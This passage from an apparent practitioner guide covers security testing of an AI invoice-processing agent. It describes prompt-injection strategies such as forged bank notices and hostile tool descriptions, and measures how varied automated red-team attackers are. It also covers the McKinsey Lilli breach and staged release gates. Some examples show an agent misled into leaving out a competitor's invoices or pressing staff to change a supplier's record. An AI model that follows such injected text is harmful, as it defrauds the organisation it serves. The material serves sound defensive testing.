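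To test this explanation, the researchers needed to count strategies instead of texts. A language model first described how each successful attack redirected the agent, omitting details such as names and account numbers. A program converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and searched for a small "dictionary" of recurring strategies that could be combined to reproduce them. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well this dictionary explained a set of unfamiliar attacks.

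If an automated attacker keeps discovering new strategies, its dictionary should explain unfamiliar attacks better and better. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early and sometimes fell. The researchers' own attacker reached about 0.6. It earns an extra reward of

*s* × (1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *E* is how well the existing dictionary explains the attack. A successful attack with an old trick therefore earns almost no extra reward, while one with a new trick earns nearly the full amount.

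Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against agents trained with the complete PIPETTE system. That is a large improvement, but the system also trains the agent in a new way, so greater variety may not explain all of it. The dictionary score depends on language models' judgements, and He and colleagues checked it against only one family of unfamiliar attacks.

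Human red teams can repeat themselves too. In Gray Swan's competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers removed exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, but counted an attack as new if its wording differed even slightly.

A company should therefore ask how many different strategies were used in a large set of attacks. "We tested the invoice agent against 5,000 successful attacks" might mean 5,000 versions of the same false bank notice. The company could learn more from forty attacks that included a false bank notice, a forged approval, an altered scan and a misleading error message. A more useful report would list each distinct strategy, where it entered the system and what it was meant to achieve.

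### Which comparisons are valid

Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.3% in Gray Swan's competition and 79.5% in AgentRedBench, Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark of workplace services. The competition divided successes by all attempts and usually required the agent to hide what it had done. AgentRedBench counted the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within five attempts, included partial successes and did not require concealment. Dingeto and Leeney also used Haiku to filter the scenarios, and they call their absolute rates an upper bound. Because the measures differ, comparing one company's agent on the first with another's on the second would not show which was safer.

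In an earlier Gray Swan contest, in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). The success rate of 3.4% was almost the same as the 3.2% in the later contest. This does not show that agents had failed to improve, because the two contests used different models, scenarios and rules.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two success rates makes sense only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. They liken careless use of success rates to a medical trial that reports three-year survival on the old treatment but two-year survival on the new one. A larger trial or a statistical test would not fix the problem, because the researchers would be measuring the wrong thing more precisely.

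For agents, a fair comparison needs the same attacker effort, the same permissions and the same definition of success.

**Effort** includes the number of attempts, the time available and what the attacker knows. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a chatbot called Vicuna to answer forbidden requests. One method repeatedly rewords the request and could try up to 25 responses. The other wraps the request in layers of fiction and had only one. Rewording led by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed each method five responses, and also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, rewording fell 50 points behind.

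To test a new version of the invoice agent with equal effort, the team should give an attacker as much time with it as was spent on the old one. Reusing saved attacks instead would favour the new version, just as it favours a repaired one. Even with equal numbers of attempts, the effort may be unequal if one attacker uses a much more powerful model to write them.

Permissions affect red-team results because an agent without a payment tool cannot make a bad payment, even if its model is easy to manipulate. A company choosing between two models should therefore test both with the same harness and tools. If it is comparing two complete designs, the difference in permissions is part of the test, but it should attribute a better result to the design rather than the model.

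A red-team test also needs to place hostile text where a real attacker could. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical hostile text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among 13 models, the model that was safer in one position was not the safer one in the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. These were extreme cases, and for the median model, testing outputs alone understated the higher of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points. The company writes the invoice agent's tool descriptions itself, so its team can reasonably concentrate on emails and attachments unless it adopts tools from an outside supplier.

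The kind of work an agent does can have just as large an effect. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first result, but it would be of little use to a customer who planned to let the agent operate a desktop.

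**The definition of success** can change a result more than the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues translated forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Their success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the response answered the request. Many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English. This experiment tested older chatbots, but careless grading can also inflate attack success rates for agents, for instance by counting an agent's warning about a fraud as obedience to the fraudster.

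The company could compare two versions of its agent fairly by giving both the same tools and permissions and running each version ten times on each of 300 scenarios, sampled from the same range of suppliers and invoices. Code would check the account number in every draft, and a red-teamer with full knowledge of the controls would spend two days testing each version.

Suppose the new version creates no bad drafts in any of the 300 scenarios, but the red-teamer gets one through with a forged credit note on the second afternoon. The team could report that ten attempts of the kind it sampled would probably succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios, that a well-informed attacker needed less than two days to find a way in, and that it had not tested attacks through the supplier database. Before release, the company has to fix the weakness that the forged credit note exposed, even if the first finding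 looks good in a summary.

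## Combining agent tests with conventional software protections

Most of the invoice agent is ordinary software. An attacker who cannot fool the model could still steal a password, exploit an outdated library or change a supplier's record in the database. The company therefore has to test its conventional protections as well as the agent's behaviour, and then test the whole system, because a fault in one part can undo the protection in another.

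### The parts of the agent and their tests

The table divides the invoice agent into eight parts. For each part, the last column gives a behavioural test to supplement the conventional one.

| Part | Main threat | Conventional protection | Test of that protection | Agent test that adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | Someone rewrites the standing instructions | Restricted editing rights and a record of every version | Try to edit the instructions from an ordinary employee's account | Run the stored attacks on each new version |
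| Retrieved data | An email contains malware or false instructions | Malware scanning and checks on the sender's address | Send a harmless test virus and a forged sender address | Send a false bank notice by the normal route |
| Harness | A bug lets a tool call run before its check | Code review and unit tests | Feed the harness scripted model outputs, some of them malformed | Make tools time out and watch what the agent does next |
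| Tool connectors | A tool accepts a request it should reject | Checks on every field of a request | Send crafted tool calls without the model | Try to provoke a permitted but harmful call |
| Identity and permissions | The agent has more access than it needs | A separate account with minimal rights | Log in as the agent and try forbidden actions | Plant a password and see whether the agent uses it |
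| Database | An outsider reads or alters records | Parameterised queries and limited write access | Scan the database's interfaces, then have an expert attack them | Alter a supplier's record and see whether anyone notices |
| Libraries | Outside code contains a known flaw | An inventory of components and prompt updates | Compare the inventory with lists of known flaws | Rerun scenarios after an update, since a new PDF reader may extract hidden text that the old one dropped |
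| Host and network | An intruder, or the agent, reaches other systems | Isolation and limits on outgoing traffic | Try to reach blocked addresses from the host | Put a link in an invoice and watch for outgoing requests |

Testers can easily overlook the search system that many agents use to find relevant documents and pass them to the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends querying that system directly, with different users' credentials, to see whether it returns anything those users are not allowed to read. If it does, it fails the test even if the model would have declined to use the material. For the invoice agent, a tester could request one supplier's orders from the order tool and check that the results include no rival's prices.

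Permissions can also be out of date. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old decisions and can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. A tester could look for the same fault by withdrawing the invoice agent's right to create drafts partway through a run and checking whether it can still create one.

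### Access control without the model, and then with it

Every tool call from the invoice agent should pass through a gateway, ordinary code that checks whether the agent may make that call. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send crafted tool calls straight to the gateway, without involving the model.

One reason to test the gateway directly is that a good model rarely sends it forbidden requests. A hostile email tests the gateway's account-number rule only if the model tries to use the wrong account. If the model does that once in every 100 emails, a team that sends 1,000 emails will test the rule about ten times. A short script can send 1,000 forbidden drafts straight to the gateway in minutes, including some that no model is likely to write. The results are also easier to interpret, because ordinary code should treat the same request the same way every time.

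Crafted calls also expose limits that exist only in the agent's instructions. Suppose the daily payment limit is written in the standing instructions but not programmed into the payment tool. With a model that reliably follows instructions, the limit might appear to work in every sandbox run. A crafted draft that exceeded it would still go through, because the draft would bypass the model and the tool would not check the limit. An attacker who had taken control of the model could also exceed the limit.

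For the invoice agent, the crafted calls should include an unknown account number, one supplier's name with another's account, a negative amount, a missing purchase order and an expired credential. They should also include permitted drafts, since a gateway that rejected everything would pass all the other tests.

The team then has to test the whole system with the model, because the gateway can check only the calls it receives. A series of permitted calls can still do harm. The agent may also respond badly when the gateway rejects a call, as in the earlier trace, where it asked finance staff to change the supplier's record.

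Each test can find failures that the other misses. Suppose the payment tool still accepts an old form of the draft request, which skips the account-number rule. The harness always uses the new form, so thousands of sandbox runs would never reveal the fault, but an intruder with the agent's credentials could exploit it immediately. **A crafted call in the old format would find it.**

Now suppose a dishonest supplier sends an email saying that a competitor's invoices are duplicates, and the agent leaves them out. The competitor goes unpaid, although the agent has made no call that the gateway could reject. **Only a test with the model would find this failure.**

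### An old flaw in McKinsey's AI platform

In February 2026 the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, the AI platform that staff at the consultancy McKinsey use to search internal documents, analyse data and prepare presentations. CodeWall says in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its AI agent carried out the attack without a password and gained full read and write access to the main database within two hours.

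The attack exploited conventional software flaws in the Lilli platform and did not involve fooling its model. Some of the platform's interfaces did not require a login, and one of them was vulnerable to SQL injection, a type of flaw security teams have known about since the 1990s. The developers had protected most of the database query in the usual way but left one part open. Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing.

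CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so its account of the damage calls for some caution. It reported access to 46.5 million chat messages and a list of 728,000 sensitive file names. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a source close to McKinsey said the files themselves were stored elsewhere and had been safe throughout. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability but said an investigation supported by an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone unauthorised had accessed confidential client information. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* cites the security analyst Edward Kiledjian, who thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but did not clearly distinguish being able to reach data from taking it.

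The database also held Lilli's standing instructions, which created a more unusual danger. CodeWall did not report changing them, but says an attacker could have done so with a single request. Lilli might then have given consultants subtly wrong financial advice or put confidential information into its answers. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, who called the flaws "Classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system". Rai also thought the writable instructions created a risk beyond an ordinary data breach.

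A red team that only tried prompt injection would almost certainly have missed this flaw. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, security researchers who ran their own test after reading about McKinsey, argue that the worst vulnerabilities in company AI assistants often have nothing to do with manipulating the model. They blame how quickly companies connect assistants to internal documents and login systems. But conventional testing can also fall short, as automated scans had missed the flaw. Finding it took an attacker that could follow up an odd error message, which a skilled human penetration tester can also do.

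The invoice agent could have the same problem. If its standing instructions were in the order database, one injection flaw would let an attacker rewrite them and also change the supplier records that the account-number rule relies on, so two layers of defence would fail together. The company should instead keep the instructions in a file that neither the agent nor any web service can edit, and have the harness compare them with an approved copy before each run. To test this, someone can change one word of the file in the sandbox and confirm that the agent does not start.

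### One change from development to wider use

Suppose the company wants the agent, instead of staff, to email suppliers whose invoices lack a purchase order number. This would give the agent a new way to communicate with outsiders, so the change should go through every stage of testing.

Component tests come first. The developers build a tool that can reply only to each supplier's address on file. They review the code, check its libraries for known flaws and send crafted calls to the gateway, including one with an outside address and one with a hidden second recipient.

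The agent then uses the tool in sandbox runs. In one scenario, a supplier's mailbox sends an automatic reply, the agent answers it, and the two exchange messages all morning. The developers add a limit of one email per invoice, test it with crafted calls and run the scenarios again.

During red teaming, a tester posing as a supplier asks why the company has queried an invoice, and the agent's reply mentions a competitor's price. The developers decide that the model does not need to write these emails. Ordinary code will fill in a fixed template, and the model will only choose which invoice the email concerns. They then rerun the earlier tests on the new design.

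During two weeks in shadow mode, staff compare the agent's unsent emails with their own. They discover that several suppliers want queries sent to a different person, a detail nobody had included in the sandbox. But shadow mode cannot show how suppliers would respond to the agent's emails, because they never receive them.

The company then releases the agent with limited permissions. The agent can email twenty long-standing suppliers, up to ten times a day, and a member of staff approves each message. If this goes well, the company adds more suppliers in stages. ASD's ACSC recommends phased deployment like this, in which an agent's access and independence increase gradually. It also advises organisations to be able to restore an earlier version of the agent, and to evaluate the agent continuously so that they know when to expand or reduce its role.

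A release gate at the end of each stage tells the team whether to continue. The gates for this change might look like this:

| Stage | Example release gate |
|---|---|
| Component tests | The gateway rejects every forbidden call and accepts every permitted one, and no library has a known serious flaw |
| Sandbox runs | No forbidden outcome in 300 scenarios run ten times each, and at least 95% of ordinary invoices handled correctly |
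| Red teaming | After two days of attacks by someone who knows the controls, no unrepaired route to a forbidden outcome |
| Shadow mode | Over two weeks, no harmful replies, and at least 95% that staff would have sent |
| Limited permissions | Four weeks without a forbidden outcome, and a successful rehearsal of switching the tool off |
| Wider use | No final gate, but any forbidden outcome returns the tool to limited permissions |

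The gates keep usefulness and harm separate, so a high score for ordinary invoices cannot make up for a leaked price. A single failure in the component tests should also stop the release, because an attacker could exploit a faulty rule every time. Some risk remains even after a clean sandbox result, for the statistical reasons given earlier, so the company still limits the tool's first real use.

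Gates should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. The US regulator of national banks takes this approach in a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026), which points out that a simple agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By the same reasoning, a tool that lets the invoice agent release payments would need much stricter gates than one that lets it request a missing order number.

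### Which changes require retesting

A change does not always require the whole sequence again. The team can choose tests according to what the change could affect:

- **A new model** requires new sandbox runs, red teaming and a period in shadow mode. The crafted calls matter less, because they never involved the old model.
- **New instructions or tool descriptions** require sandbox runs and the stored attacks. If the new wording concerns payments, a person should attack the agent as well.
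- **A new tool, permission or source of data** requires every stage, because it gives the agent a new way to do harm or an attacker a new way in.
- **A change to a rule in the gateway** requires the crafted calls and some sandbox runs, since the agent may react differently to a new error message.
- **A library update** requires component tests and the stored attacks.

Some changes happen without the company's involvement. A model provider may switch to a newer version, or a criminal may invent a new attack. The company should stay on one model version where the provider allows it, and repeat the tests on a schedule even when nothing seems to have changed.

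### Turning an incident into a regression test

A regression test checks that an old fault has not returned. Production incidents are a good source of these tests, because they include combinations of events that nobody thought to simulate.

Suppose finance staff find that the agent has drafted a payment for an invoice the company paid last month. The supplier had sent the invoice again under a new number. The duplicate alert compares invoice numbers, so it did not go off. The company suspends the agent's right to create drafts and saves the trace.

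The team then recreates the incident in the sandbox with a fictional supplier, keeping the same sequence of emails and the same software versions. In six of 20 runs, the agent creates a duplicate draft. In the other 14, it notices that the company has already paid for the order.

The team adds two tests after the incident. A component test sends the alert two drafts with the same order and amount but different invoice numbers. A sandbox scenario gives the agent the repeated invoice. The team runs both tests on the old version first, to confirm that they detect the fault, and then on the repaired one. The scenario needs several runs each time, because a fault that appears in 30% of runs has about a 3% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs.

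The team also adds a scenario with two genuine deliveries of equal value against one order. Without it, a fix that blocked honest invoices might look like a success. The company then adds all three tests to the set it runs after relevant changes.

Before the agent resumes work, someone should check that the repair holds. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also recommends verifying and strengthening containment first. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the three US agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. They define a control incident as one involving significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, which would exclude a hijacked invoice agent. The company should follow the same procedure whether or not an attacker was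 involved, since it may not know at first.

Near misses can produce useful tests too. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to prioritise reviewing cases where a guardrail intervened or a person rejected an agent's action. If the account-number rule blocks a real draft, the team can add the email that prompted it to the sandbox before a similar one causes a loss.

### NIST's control overlays for agents

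Many organisations already manage security with NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for computer systems of all kinds. They usually start with a baseline, a standard selection of controls for systems of a given importance. An overlay adapts that selection to a particular technology by choosing relevant controls, changing their wording or adding guidance. NIST is developing overlays for AI, including agents, and says organisations will be free to use as much or as little of them as they like.

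In a January outline, NIST (2026) matches known attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue. It assumes that an organisation already has the baseline for systems of moderate importance, then tailors the controls to a particular use of AI. For example, the baseline already requires least privilege, which means giving each user only the access they need. NIST keeps this requirement and adds guidance that it should also apply to models and the pipelines that supply their data.

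That outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. NIST has not yet published a draft overlay for agents, and the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed" uses. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single-agent system as one that plans and acts with limited human supervision, and a multi-agent system as several such agents working together. That document has the project's old name. The project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

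Companies may have to wait some time for the volume on agents, which is the last in a planned series of five that NIST hopes to finish in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST first aimed to publish its first draft overlay around the end of 2025, then by June 2026, but the project's page lists only the January outline and an earlier concept paper.

Related work is further along. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The January outline uses an earlier edition to choose controls, so the new one will probably influence the agent overlay. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a separate NIST series on identifying agents and managing what they are authorised to do.

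NIST's decision to extend its existing catalogue has wide support. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that this was the most common position among respondents to the government's questions about agent security. Amazon and Microsoft were among them, and both have an interest in avoiding new rules. But the national cyber agencies also advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. NIST's slide deck *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* says the controls for AI will "largely be similar" to those for any software. The McKinsey case supports this view, since ordinary controls on logins and database queries would have stopped the attack.

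An overlay can specify which controls the company should have, but it cannot show whether they work against a particular email. It may also offer little to a small business that lacks the baseline NIST assumes. The company need not wait for the agent volume, because many of the relevant controls are already in the catalogue. It can apply least privilege (AC-06) to the agent's database account, input validation (SI-10) to the payment tool and change control (CM-03) to the standing instructions, then use penetration testing (CA-08) to look for ways around them.

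### Cost, delay and false assurance

This testing may cost more than the invoice agent saves. Building a realistic sandbox and checking the results will probably cost more than running the agent. At an assumed 20p per run, 300 scenarios repeated ten times would cost £600, which might not pay for two days of an expert's time. The company should count all of this as part of the price of the agent. If the total is too high, ordinary software could match most invoices to orders and leave the rest to staff. ASD's ACSC similarly suggests that organisations consider simpler ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks that have little value.

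Testing also causes delay. Two weeks in shadow mode and four with limited permissions are reasonable for a new feature but not for an urgent repair. According to CodeWall, McKinsey secured the exposed interfaces the day after receiving its first warning. If McKinsey had insisted on two weeks of shadow mode, its database would have remained open during that time. A company therefore needs a fast route for urgent fixes and for changes that only reduce an agent's access. On this route, it would run the crafted calls and stored attacks the same day and fuller tests afterwards.

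Good test results may even speed up adoption of a new agent. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents to the US government's questions widely saw security concerns as a barrier to using agents. A finance director who has seen how the invoice agent handles forged bank notices has a better basis for approving it than one who has seen only a sales demonstration.

False assurance is harder to deal with. McKinsey's scans had found no problems, and a manager who sees an agent pass all five gates may assume that no problems remain. Testing less would help only if it made the company more cautious about what it let the agent do. A better response is to list the untested risks beside each result, as OWASP's coverage rules require, and to keep the fixed limits on payments however well the agent performs. The company should be especially suspicious of a proposal to remove a limit because the agent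 has never reached it in testing.

### What a small team should do first

A team of two or three people cannot do everything described here, so it should start with measures that reduce harm whatever the cause:

1. **Remove access that the agent does not need.** Give it a separate account, let it read only the data its task requires, and keep it from releasing payments. This limits the damage from attacks, mistakes and unauthorised shortcuts alike.
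2. **Put the payment rules in ordinary code and send crafted calls to test them.** A simple set of calls may take only an afternoon to write, and the team can reuse it after every change.
3. **Secure the surrounding software.** Require a login for every interface, install updates promptly and store the standing instructions outside the database.
4. **Keep traces, and practise switching the agent off.** Otherwise the team may be unable to stop an incident or find out what happened.
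5. **Write about thirty sandbox scenarios.** Cover each attacker in the threat model and include plenty of honest invoices, then run each scenario several times.
6. **Ask someone who did not build the agent to attack it for a day.** They are more likely to try something that its developers never considered.

The order also reflects how long the benefits last. A restricted account and a tested payment rule will still protect the company after it changes the model, while sandbox and red-team results can quickly become outdated. The first two steps make the later ones easier, because an agent that can do less has fewer forbidden outcomes to test.

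The team can leave automated attackers, model judges and public competitions until it has finished these steps. If it cannot complete even the first four, it should keep the agent away from payments and give the agent lower-risk work, such as sorting the invoice mailbox for staff.
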